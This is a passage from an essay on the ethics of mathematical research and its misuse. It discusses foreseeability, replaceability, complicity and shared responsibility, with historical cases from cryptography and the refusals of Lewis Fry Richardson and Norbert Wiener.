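The chance of at least one misuse is therefore about 87 per cent. With 1,000 users it is over 99.99 per cent. (Independence matters a lot here. If all 200 people rely on one piece of software, so that either all of them misuse the result or none does, the chance of any misuse is only 1 per cent, although the average number of misuses is still two.)

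Now suppose each of the 200 users also has a 5 per cent chance of doing something valuable with the result. The chance of at least one benefit is 1 − 0.95<sup>200</sup>, which is more than 99.99 per cent. An author who does both sums learns that her result will have many users. She would get similar answers for a sorting algorithm, a theorem in statistics or the fast Fourier transform, so she cannot use the sums to choose which of these to work on. The only policy they could support is giving up general research altogether, which would also give up the benefits.

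This is a problem for blunt statements of Douglas's view. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* says that it is reckless to recognise plausible unintended effects and do nothing about them. Taken literally, that would make it reckless to publish a statistics theorem while realising that, among its many uses, some will probably be harmful. The definition in Douglas's 2003 paper avoids this, because a risk that comes with almost all useful knowledge is not automatically unreasonable. To call the risk unreasonable, one would need to know something specific about the result, for instance that a single misuse could kill thousands, or that criminals would gain far more from it than anyone else.

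### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know which risks are worth taking. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, in 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that the effects of our acts that we can see are a tiny part of all their effects, so if the rightness of an act depended on its total consequences, we would have no clue which acts were right.

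The usual reply is that the invisible effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among this woman's descendants than among anyone else's, so he could ignore the possibility and go by the effects he could see. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for cases like the bandit's, which she calls simple. She thinks it fails for complex cases, where we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

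Euler's case was simple. In 1763 he had no reason to think his theorem would help extortionists more than doctors. Someone working on factoring today is in a complex case, with definite reasons for hope and for worry. Suppose that releasing a new method will certainly save 10 lives, and that there is some probability *p* that it leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of lives saved is

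10 − 1,000*p*

Releasing the method saves 5 lives on average if *p* is 0.5 per cent, but loses 10 if *p* is 2 per cent. Above 1 per cent, the expected deaths outnumber the lives saved, and nobody has records of enough similar releases to tell whether *p* is 0.5 or 2 per cent.

Authors are not exempt just because they cannot tell what the overall effects of their work will be. That ignorance undermines the defence of research as much as the criticism of it. Bridgman's argument about burdens assumes that free research does more good than harm overall, and someone who has no clue about the total cannot assume that. Most duties also apply whether or not we know the total. The bandit, for example, had an excellent reason not to kill the woman, whatever her descendants did.

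Uncertainty can also be a reason to find out more. Suppose the author thinks 0.5 per cent and 2 per cent are equally likely. The average is 1.25 per cent, so releasing the method would mean losing 2.5 lives on average, and she should hold it back. If a month of asking specialists would tell her which figure is right, she could release the method if it is the lower one and hold it back otherwise. That plan saves 2.5 lives on average. Greaves would object that the author has no basis for treating the two figures as equally likely, and Greaves may be right. The inquiry could still be worth a month if somebody knows more than the author does.

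### Credit and blame

Mathematicians do sometimes claim to foresee the uses of their work. *Vassar Lecture* (Harris, 2019), the slides for a talk on ethics, sets Hardy's remarks about useless number theory beside a 2017 grant proposal that cites the field's "direct practical relevance" and mentions cryptography and digital security. Michael Harris, himself a number theorist, only implies what others have said more openly, that mathematicians who claim credit for the applications when they want money cannot disown the harms.

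The argument must assume that if an author's connection to a good use is close enough to earn her credit, the same kind of connection to a bad use earns her blame. Douglas holds a similar view, since she expects "broad symmetries" between what deserves praise and what deserves blame. The premise does rule out a common inconsistency, which is to disown harms because other people chose to cause them, but still take credit for benefits that also depended on other people's choices. If the extortionist's free choice spares Euler any blame for CryptoLocker, then the free choices of Netscape's engineers also deny him credit for online shopping.

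An applicant can resist the argument by pointing out that she never asked for moral credit. She said that money spent on number theory tends to produce useful things, which is a claim about the field. Consistency obliges her to admit that it tends to produce harmful things as well, and a funder might like to see that in the proposal. It does not oblige her to accept blame for any of them, because blame also depends on what she knew and whether the risk was reasonable. (She may simply have been exaggerating to get the grant, in which case she is guilty of exaggerating.)

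People also seem to treat praise and blame differently. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and does not care at all what it does to the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had done so intentionally. When it helped, only 23 per cent said the same. This weakens the premise, but it won't comfort mathematicians, since it suggests that people will blame them for harmful side effects without praising them for helpful ones.

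The grant proposal is more useful as evidence of what its author knew. Someone who writes that her research on factoring matters to digital security cannot later say she never realized that fast factoring would damage it, but her proposal is not evidence that she could have predicted ransomware. Harris adds in *Do Mathematicians Have Responsibilities?* that mathematicians should not treat "useful" as a neutral word, since decision-makers want new methods of mass surveillance as well as new treatments. An applicant who promises useful results without asking who wants them misses an easy chance to find out.

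### What an author can still be blamed for

It makes sense to blame an author for a harm if someone in her position could have foreseen that kind of harm at the time, and she took an unreasonable risk of it. Young and Yung foresaw extortion by encryption, since they warned of it. Whether they were reckless depends on whether their warning was likely to help defenders more than criminals, and it is reasonable to think it was. A group that computed the lookup table for a widely used prime and left it on an open server would be much harder to defend, because the table has only one use, which anyone able to build it would know.

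Authors also have a weaker duty to find out how their work might be used. The Toronto Resolution, a set of principles that a workshop of scholars drew up in 1991 and that Harris includes in his slides, acknowledges that it is generally difficult to anticipate all the consequences of research. It still asks scholars to try to foresee the applications of their work, track them as they develop, and choose or redirect the work accordingly. It also asks them to make all basic results universally available, which leaves them more control over what they work on than over who reads it.

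How much effort an author puts into finding out how a result might be misused should depend on how much there is to learn and how bad the harm could be. Euler could have spent the rest of his life on the question and learned nothing. A number theorist whose theorem concerns the curves used in a current cipher could write to a cryptographer, and it seems reasonable to expect her to spend a day or two on the question.

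## Does it matter that others contributed, or that someone else would have done it?

Suppose the number theorist spends her two days asking and learns that her theorem could help break a cipher. She might still excuse herself by saying that somebody else would have found the theorem soon anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called this "the normal excuse" in 2023. She might also say that the attackers need a thousand other people's results, so hers hardly counts.

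People often confuse these two excuses because both conclude "so I made no difference". The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh separates them in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023). A hangman's act has a very large effect, but another hangman will do it if he resigns. Dropping a crisp packet in a park has a very small effect, but nobody else would have dropped it if the litterer hadn't. A good reply to the litterer's excuse may therefore not answer the hangman's at all.

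### "Someone else would have done it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would have done it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that another scientist will do it if he refuses. A contract killer could usually say the same, and few of us would excuse him. But anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the argument hard to answer, because the consequences seem the same either way.

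Glover thinks the popular answer, asking what would happen if everybody did it, fails because of a point made by the philosopher David Lyons. To be fair to the scientist, we have to describe his situation fully and ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job *when an equally able person would otherwise take it*, and in that case not much would change.

Glover answers that the consequences are seldom the same. A scientist who refuses a weapons research job can do something useful instead, whereas the person who gets it may have had no such plans. Refusing on principle can make weapons research slightly less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who took the job planning to work slowly would have to lie every day, and people find it hard to confine lying to one part of their lives. Glover admits that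 these side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do better by taking the job.

Bernard Williams had described a similar scientist, George, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George's rival for the job would pursue the research with far more zeal, so George would slow it down by accepting. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work went against his deepest commitments. Glover calls this kind of view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Nobel lecture in which the novelist said that lies may come into the world, but not through him.

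Glover's main complaint about the principle is that other people suffer when someone follows it. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. A visitor who refuses avoids killing anyone, but nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Williams agreed that the visitor should probably shoot, but objected to how easy utilitarians found the question. In a later essay, he answered the charge of self-indulgence by arguing that someone who refuses need not be thinking about his own virtue. George, for example, may be thinking about what the weapons do to people.

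A plainer reply to the excuse is that a wrong can be mine even if it would have happened anyway. In Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, some young men come across an old person alone, and one of them is determined that they should rob the person. If one of his friends commits the robbery instead, the friend is obviously still to blame. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, defend the general claim that people can be responsible for outcomes they could not have prevented.

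This reply works well against the robber but less well against a mathematician, because robbery is wrong whoever does it and proving a theorem is not. A mathematician who took no unreasonable risk needs no excuse, and for one who recklessly published an attack on a working cipher, "someone else would have been just as reckless" is a bad excuse. So whether someone else would have done it has little bearing on whether she is to blame. It matters more for judging how much harm she added and what she should do next.

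### Where replaceability should change a decision

*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have produced the same result if the author had not. It can be a good reason for choosing one course over another. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people on your own somewhere else. Leaving saves ten more lives, because the miners will be rescued either way. Dividing the credit for the miners equally would make staying seem better, since your share would be 25 lives.

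MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to jobs. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. He applies the reasoning to harmful jobs too. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and spent the money on saving 1,200 Jews. MacAskill does not defend contract killing on these grounds, and he is willing to grant that George should refuse.

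The comparison with a single replacement is too simple, though, because the replacement usually leaves another job, which a third person then fills, and so on down a chain (Todd, 2012, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*). If George refuses, the weapons laboratory may lose very little, but a school somewhere may lose its chemistry teacher. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the replaceability argument, warned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that anyone using it to show that a job has little impact needs a much more detailed analysis. It added that people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable in it. A mathematician who is very good at the problem she is working on should therefore be wary of assuming that someone else would have done the work.

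### What an author adds by being early

If an author had not proved her theorem, somebody else would probably have proved it later, so the harm she adds depends on how much later. Suppose that a result does 100 units of harm a year, and will go on doing so until people abandon the vulnerable technology in 30 years' time. The total is

30 × 100 = 3,000 units

Without her, someone else would have found the result two years later. The world would have had 28 years of harm, or 2,800 units, so her marginal contribution is 3,000 − 2,800 = 200 units. In general, someone who brings forward *h* units of harm a year by *d* years adds *h* × *d*, however long the harm goes on afterwards.

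(This depends on the harm ending on a fixed date. If it lasts 30 years from whenever the result appears, the total is 3,000 either way, and the author has only made it start and finish sooner.)

The benefits shrink in the same way. If the result also does 150 units of good a year, the total is 4,500, but the author added only 300. Her net effect falls from 1,500 units of good to 100. It can't switch between good and bad, because the harm and the benefit shrink in the same proportion. An author who accepts blame for only two years of harm should claim credit for only two years of benefit.

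Replaceability is also usually uncertain. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else would have found the result two years later, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody would have found it in the whole 30 years. The expected harm is

0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 760 units

That is nearly four times as much as before, and 600 of the 760 units come from the less likely case. A mathematician who is fairly sure she is replaceable shouldn't do the sum as if she were certain.

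The model greatly underestimates the harm added by an early attack if defenders are unprepared. Suppose engineers will finish replacing a vulnerable cipher in two years, and that until then an attack on it would do 1,000 units of harm a year instead of 100. If the attack appears now, the total over 30 years is 2 × 1,000 + 28 × 100 = 4,800. If it appears in two years, the total is 28 × 100 = 2,800. The author adds 2,000 units by being two years early, ten times what the simple model gives. Being early can also help defenders. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE before anyone depended on it, and the same attack ten years later might have done great damage.

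Another assumption of the model is that it doesn't matter who gets the tool first. If the other person close to finding an attack works for an intelligence agency, not publishing now may mean that only the agency has the attack for several years.

### How replaceable are mathematicians?

The main evidence that discoverers are replaceable is that two or more people often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the history of science contains thousands of them. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives the standard mathematical example, the invention of calculus by both Newton and Leibniz. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved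 the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less frequent among larger numbers.

In 1961, Merton went further and suggested that all discoveries are multiples in principle, even those that seem to have only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One piece of evidence is that the physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished when he died, and other people made them again.

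But Merton was more careful than people who use his work as an excuse. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". We know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If it takes fifty people to make a solution likely, funding only one of them may mean that nobody finds it for a long time. Merton also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many less talented scientists. If he was right, the best mathematicians are the hardest to replace, so they have the least reason to say that someone else would have done their work.

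*Multiple Discovery* (2026) describes critics who complain that Merton's theory does not account for things discovered only once. A defender of Merton can answer that people stop working on a discovery once someone else publishes it, so several others may have been close to making it too. That is surely true sometimes, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any lone discovery could have had a rival nobody knows about.

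Public-key cryptography is an unusually well-documented case of multiple discovery. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, he was intrigued by a classified American idea in which the receiver of a message does all the work of hiding it. In 1970 he wrote a secret paper proving that a cipher of this kind was possible, though his version was too impractical to use.

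His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical one. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver picks two primes and sends out their product, much as Alice does in RSA. The main difference is that Cocks used the product as the public exponent. With Alice's primes, 3 and 11, Bob would raise his message to the power 33 instead of 3. For the message 4, the remainder is still 31. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a method for agreeing on a key that was very close to the one Diffie and Hellman published two years later.

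GCHQ began releasing these papers in December 1997, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Ellis was about six years ahead of Diffie and Hellman. Cocks found the RSA cipher more than three years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, so they can say that somebody else would have found it.

However, GCHQ kept its version secret for more than twenty years, so Zimmermann could not have built PGP on it, nor could criminals have built CryptoLocker. GCHQ had made the discovery too, but someone else would have had to publish it, and someone probably would have. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was working on a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line, and he had no reason to keep it secret.

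Some results have waited much longer than three years. People multiplied large numbers in much the same way for many centuries, and in 1960 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he thought no essentially faster method existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found one within a week. To multiply 23 by 14, the usual method needs four small multiplications. Karatsuba's needs three:

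1. Multiply the tens digits: 2 × 1 = 2.
2. Multiply the units digits: 3 × 4 = 12.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25. Subtract the two earlier answers to get 25 − 2 − 12 = 11.

The product is 2 hundreds, 11 tens and 12 units, or 322. The trick saves one multiplication in four, and a computer can apply it again to each half of a long number, then to each quarter, and so on. For numbers of 1,024 digits, it cuts about a million small multiplications to 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. Software now uses it to multiply large numbers, including those in ciphers.

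Karatsuba's method needs only school algebra, so someone could have found it in 1700 and would have brought it forward by 260 years. The attack on SIKE could also have come earlier, though by less. Its main ingredients were all in print by 2011, but nobody combined them for another eleven years.

An author usually can't know whether someone else would soon have proved her result, but she can look for signs. If three other groups are working on the problem with a technique that appeared last year, one of them probably would have. If the problem has been open for decades and nobody she knows is working on it, she should not assume that anyone would have solved it within two years.

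### "I was one of thousands"

An author who is hard to replace can still say that her contribution was tiny. Glover's best-known answer to this is a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, since nobody would notice losing a single bean. They leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English wording quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

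Glover concludes that if a hundred similar acts together make a noticeable difference, each act makes a hundredth of that difference. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no one could notice the effect of that act alone.

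Parfit also describes a case about doing good. Ten thousand men are dying of thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, whose contents will be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man one extra drop, which he would not notice. Philosophers such as Shelly Kagan answer that some drop must make a difference, so each pint has a chance of being the one that matters. This reasoning works well for buying chickens. If a shop orders 25 chickens for every 25 it sells, each chicken bought has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average it adds one chicken to the shop's orders.

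The philosopher Julia Nefsky denies that Kagan's argument works for drops. She thinks there is no precise point at which one more drop makes a thirsty man feel better, so no pint has any chance of being the one that matters. Kagan's side replies that if no single drop ever makes a difference, then ten thousand of them can't either, which is absurd. As Venkatesh reports, Nefsky answers that this is the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Everyone has to deal with that paradox, so Kagan can't use it to prove her wrong.

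Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues instead that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. She points out that voters often think of their votes as real progress towards a result, though they know one vote won't decide it. On her account, an act can help only while the outcome might still fail to happen for lack of such acts. *What Is the Point of Helping?* raises the question of why anyone should care about helping if the outcome would have been the same without it.

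Her account does fit some mathematical work. The first clear exposition of an attack on a cipher might help criminals, but the fortieth textbook to describe it would give them no further help because they could already find a description elsewhere.

Mathematical contributions often don't simply add up. If a weapon needs every one of a thousand theorems, each mathematician who proved one made the difference between a weapon that works and one that doesn't. Yet we could hardly blame each contributor for the whole harm, or divide the blame equally among them, because either way the inventor of the decimal point would be as guilty as the designer of the warhead.

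The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 paper on public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible. Thompson preferred to look at what each official had done and known. He did not want to blame only the person at the top, who may have known little, or to blame the whole organisation, because that would let the worst offenders hide among the rest.

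Complicity ordinarily means responsibility that comes from knowingly contributing to another person's wrongdoing. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally join in, whether or not their own part changed the outcome. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single airman made much difference to the result. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend this to people who take part knowingly, even if they don't intend the group's aim.

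Nefsky objects that an appeal to participation does not explain why anyone should stay out if staying out achieves nothing. This is a good objection if we want a reason that depends on results, but it is weaker as a defence of the airman, who set out to burn a city. Either way, Kutz's view places almost no obligation on Euler, who did not join any group of extortionists.

### Grading a theorem and a consulting job

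In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a way to grade the cases in between. They make blame for complicity depend on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act, how much that act contributed or might have contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They hold that contributing knowingly is enough for complicity, whereas Kutz requires her to join in.

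Suppose a number theorist publishes a general theorem that speeds up the number field sieve. Years later, a security service wants to read the messages of peaceful dissidents, whose software relies on one particular prime. The service hires another mathematician for six months to adapt the improved sieve to that prime, and tells him why.

| Factor | The theorem | The consulting job |
|---|---|---|
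| Badness of the main wrong | Reading dissidents' messages | The same |
| Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of the contribution | She knew that somebody might attack ciphers with it | The client told him exactly |
| Knowledge that it was wrong | She had never heard of this use | He knew who the targets were |
| Importance to the attack | High, but so were many other results | High, unless the service could easily hire someone else |
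| Closeness to the wrong | Years and many people away | He works with the people who will read the messages |
| Reversibility | None after publication | Some, since he can leave before the work is finished |
| Frequency | Once | Daily for six months |
| Shared purpose | None | Perhaps none, if he only wants the fee |

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes their view as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

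Suppose we score everything from 0 to 1 and give the surveillance a badness of 1. If the theorist gets 0.2 for responsibility and 0.3 for contribution, with no shared purpose, her blame is 0.2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the consultant gets 0.9 and 0.6, his blame is 0.54, nine times as much. These scores are invented, but the order doesn't depend much on them. Doubling both of the theorist's scores raises her blame only to 0.24.

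The exact scores matter less than the fact that they are multiplied together. Euler knew nothing of extortion by encryption, so his responsibility is zero, and he gets no blame however much the criminals relied on his work. "Someone else would have taken the job" could lower the consultant's score for contribution, but not his score for responsibility. Reversibility is the only factor that counts more heavily against the theorist than the consultant. She can never take her theorem back, so she has reason to think harder before publishing than he does before starting his job.

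The second part of the formula leaves out badness, so someone who fully shares the purpose of a friend's parking offence would score as highly on it as someone who fully shares the purpose of a massacre. It is therefore safer to use the list of factors than to rely on the arithmetic.

### Responsibility without blame

All these accounts are ways of deciding whom to blame, but sometimes nobody deserves much blame. The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this was often true of the global clothing industry. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006), she observes that a factory owner who raised wages might lose orders to a harsher rival, and that the companies further up the chain are under similar pressure. Shoppers have even less control, yet garment workers go on working long hours in dangerous buildings.

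Young proposed a *social connection model*, on which everyone whose actions help to keep an unjust system going shares a responsibility to change it. The responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together. Since nobody can work on every injustice, she suggests four things to consider in deciding what to do:

- **Power.** People should concentrate on the parts of the system they can influence.
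- **Privilege.** Those who gain from the system owe more, and can usually afford more.
- **Interest.** Those who want change should take part, including the victims, who often understand the problem best.
- **Collective ability.** People who already belong to an organisation that can act should use it.

Young's argument fits general mathematics better than it fits clothing in one respect, because a mathematician who proves a widely useful theorem often has no identifiable wrongdoer to stop supplying. It fits less well in another, because Young was writing about systems that are unjust as they normally run, while most uses of the fast Fourier transform are harmless. Her argument applies more closely to cryptographers who know that millions of people rely on a weak cipher.

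Critics object that the model lets guilty people off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that it leads us to play down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), adds that someone who keeps failing to carry out a duty must eventually be to blame. This seems right, so forward-looking responsibility turns into the ordinary kind if people ignore it for long enough.

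It is harder to answer the complaint that a duty everyone shares requires little of anyone. Young's four considerations help identify who should do more. The editor of a leading cryptography journal has power, a comfortable position and an organisation to work through, while a retired topologist may have none of these. But Young lets each person decide how much to do, so the editor could sit on one committee for a year and reasonably claim to have done her share.

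## What did refusing to help achieve?

Some mathematicians have done much more than serve on a committee. Lewis Fry Richardson gave up his job, and later a line of research, partly to keep away from the armed forces. Norbert Wiener refused to send a missile engineer a copy of one of his papers. In 2020 more than 1,500 researchers joined a boycott of work with American police departments.

A refusal can prevent a harmful use, keep the person who refuses out of it, or warn other people about it, and it may do only one of these. George, the chemist in Williams's example, could have stayed out of weapons research by turning the job down. But he would not have prevented any of it, and unless he told people why he refused, he would not have warned anyone either.

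### Richardson and the poison-gas researchers

Richardson was a British mathematician and a Quaker who worked out how to forecast the weather by calculation. He joined the Meteorological Office in 1913, left in 1916 to drive an ambulance in France, and calculated a trial forecast there between journeys with the wounded. The Office took him back in 1919 to continue the work. A year later the Office became part of the Air Ministry, which also ran the Royal Air Force, and he resigned again. Ashford (2004), his former student and biographer, explains in *Richardson, Lewis Fry* that he felt unable to work directly for the armed services.

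Richardson looked for a university research post but did not find one. He spent the next twenty years teaching at a London training college and then running a technical college in Paisley. According to MacTutor's online biography *Lewis Fry Richardson*, his conscientious objection during the war barred him from university posts for good. That seems too strong, because he was offered a chair in meteorology in 1940 and turned it down. Still, resigning badly hurt his career, and it did not keep forecasting out of military hands. Meteorologists made the first successful computer forecasts in 1950 on ENIAC, a machine that the US Army had commissioned to calculate artillery tables, and Richardson was delighted with the result.

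In the 1920s he studied how the wind spreads things. Suppose two specks of dust are a metre apart. Swirls of air much smaller than a metre jostle each speck separately, and much larger ones carry both along together, so the swirls that separate them fastest are about as wide as the gap. As the gap grows, larger swirls start to pull the specks apart, and they separate faster. In 1926 Richardson published a law for this:

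K ∝ l<sup>4/3</sup>

Here l is the distance between the specks, and K measures how strongly the turbulence spreads them. If the distance is 1,000 times as large, K is 10,000 times as large (1,000<sup>4/3</sup> = 10,000). For ink spreading through still water, K would be the same at every distance.

Miles (1994) notes in *Collected Papers of Lewis Fry Richardson*, a review of Richardson's work, that Richardson fitted this law to only five observations. Richardson later admitted that any power between 1.2 and 1.5 would have fitted passably, and that he chose 4/3 partly because it simplified some integrals. It was a very good guess, since Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory gave the same power. In 1948 Richardson and the oceanographer Henry Stommel found, by watching two pieces of parsnip drift apart, that it also held in water.

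The law is general because it does not depend on what is drifting. It applies to factory smoke and floating parsnips, and also to poison gas. People who use the gas need to know how wide and thin a cloud will be when it reaches the enemy.

The meteorologist Peter Lynch tells the usual story of what happened next in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a chapter named after Richardson's own book. Richardson was distressed that the military was exploiting his turbulence research. He destroyed some of his results to keep them from military use, and he published nothing on meteorology between 1930 and 1948. Lynch cites a 1954 obituary for the destruction, and Richardson's wife Dorothy also reported it. How much he destroyed is less clear.

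Ashford gives a different reason for Richardson's change of field. As a student, Richardson had planned to spend the first half of his life on physics and then apply that training to living things, and in 1926 he followed this plan and left meteorology for psychology. Ashford's short biography does not mention gas or destroyed papers, but his longer one, from 1985, describes a request for help from Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare centre.

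That request came from Graham Sutton, a mathematician who studied gas clouds at Porton. Sutton expected Richardson to refuse, and told him that nobody could protect original work from uses its author would condemn. Sutton joined the Meteorological Office in 1928 and went to Porton after that, so his request cannot be why Richardson changed fields in 1926. It may be why Richardson destroyed papers and stayed away from the subject. There is good evidence that he destroyed some work, but the story that he gave up meteorology because of poison gas is probably too simple.

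The chemical warfare researchers at Porton managed without Richardson. *The problem of diffusion in the lower atmosphere* (Sutton, 1947) describes a theory that Porton developed between 1932 and 1938 in connection with chemical warfare. Richardson's refusal might have slowed this work, but his 1926 law was already in print. Fear of retaliation did much more than any shortage of mathematics to keep Britain from using poison gas in battle in the Second World War.

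Refusing kept Richardson out of the work, which seems to have been his main aim. Because he refused privately, he warned hardly anyone. His refusal may also have left civilians less protected, since air-raid wardens, like attackers, need to know where a gas cloud will go. When he trained as a warden during the Second World War, he was annoyed that the lessons on gas ignored his findings about wind and turbulence.

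### What Richardson did instead

Richardson also tried to use mathematics to prevent wars. He had started in France, and in 1919 he paid to print an essay called *Mathematical Psychology of War*. In his model of an arms race, each country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly when its own weapons become a burden. For two equally matched countries that each spend x on arms, the rate at which each country's spending changes is

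kx − ax + g

where k is the strength of the reaction to the rival, a is the restraining effect of the cost, and g is a standing grievance. If k is 0.2, a is 0.3 and g is 1, the rate is 1 − 0.1x, so spending settles at 10. If k rises to 0.4, the rate is 1 + 0.1x, which is always positive, and spending grows without limit. A small increase in mutual fear can therefore turn a stable situation into a runaway one, even if neither country wants a war.

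He later collected statistics on nearly 300 wars and other "deadly quarrels". No publisher would take the resulting books, so he sold them on microfilm. Lynch repeats a report that the only buyer of *Arms and Insecurity* in 1948 was the Soviet Embassy in London.

Richardson helped found the quantitative study of conflict, but there is no evidence that he prevented a war. MacTutor quotes the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who found "hardly anything in the way of new knowledge" about the causes of war in the statistical study, apart from evidence against some popular theories. For example, neither military strength nor collective security appeared significant in preventing war.

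While checking whether countries with long shared borders fight more often, Richardson noticed that the measured length of a border grows as the ruler gets shorter. Benoit Mandelbrot later drew on this to develop fractal geometry, the mathematics of shapes that look rough at every scale. So the work Richardson chose for the sake of peace also produced a general result, and he could not control its uses any better than he could control those of the law of diffusion.

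### The paper Wiener would not send

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publicly refused to share one of his wartime papers with an engineer who was working on guided missiles. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply to the engineer in January 1947. According to *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006), the engineer worked for Boeing.

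Wiener's letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), describes the paper only as one he had written for the National Defense Research Committee, which organised American weapons research during the war. The paper was almost certainly *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series* (1942), his main report for the committee, whose subject was useful for guiding missiles. Engineers called it the "Yellow Peril" because of its yellow cover and difficult mathematics.

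The report grew out of an attempt to shoot down bombers. A shell could take twenty seconds to reach a high-flying aircraft, so gunners had to aim at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated the aircraft's path as a noisy signal and looked for the method that predicted its future from its past with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses. This measure counts a miss of 20 metres as four times as bad as a miss of 10.

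A simple version uses only one past measurement. Let x be how far the aircraft is now from its average course and y how far it will be in twenty seconds, in units that make the average of both x² and y² equal to 1. Suppose the average of xy is 0.8, which means that the two distances are strongly related. If we predict y by multiplying x by some number c, the mean squared error is

1 − 1.6c + c²

If we assume that the aircraft will stay exactly as far off course as it is now, c is 1 and the error is 0.40. If we ignore the measurement, c is 0 and the error is 1. The best choice of c is 0.8, which gives an error of 0.36. Wiener solved the much harder problem of how much weight to give each part of a noisy signal's whole past. His method requires the signal to be *stationary*, meaning that its statistical pattern does not change over time.

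The theory isn't specific to aircraft. It didn't do much for the gunners, because Wiener and Bigelow's predictor performed little better than a simpler one from Bell Laboratories, and the committee ended the project. In the 1950s, geophysicists used the same mathematics to search for oil by analyzing the echoes of underground explosions.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener began by telling the engineer that the paper belonged to the government, so he could ask the government for it. He then gave his reasons for not helping:

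1. Scholars customarily give information to anyone who is serious about wanting it.
2. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving information is not always innocent, so scientists had to reconsider the custom.
3. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted with it. Spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use the weapon.
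4. Guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and would not protect civilians at home.
5. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to take responsibility for whom he told about his ideas.

He admitted that this made him the censor of his own work, but he thought military secrecy was worse, and wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He also promised to hold back any later work that could be dangerous in the hands of "irresponsible militarists."

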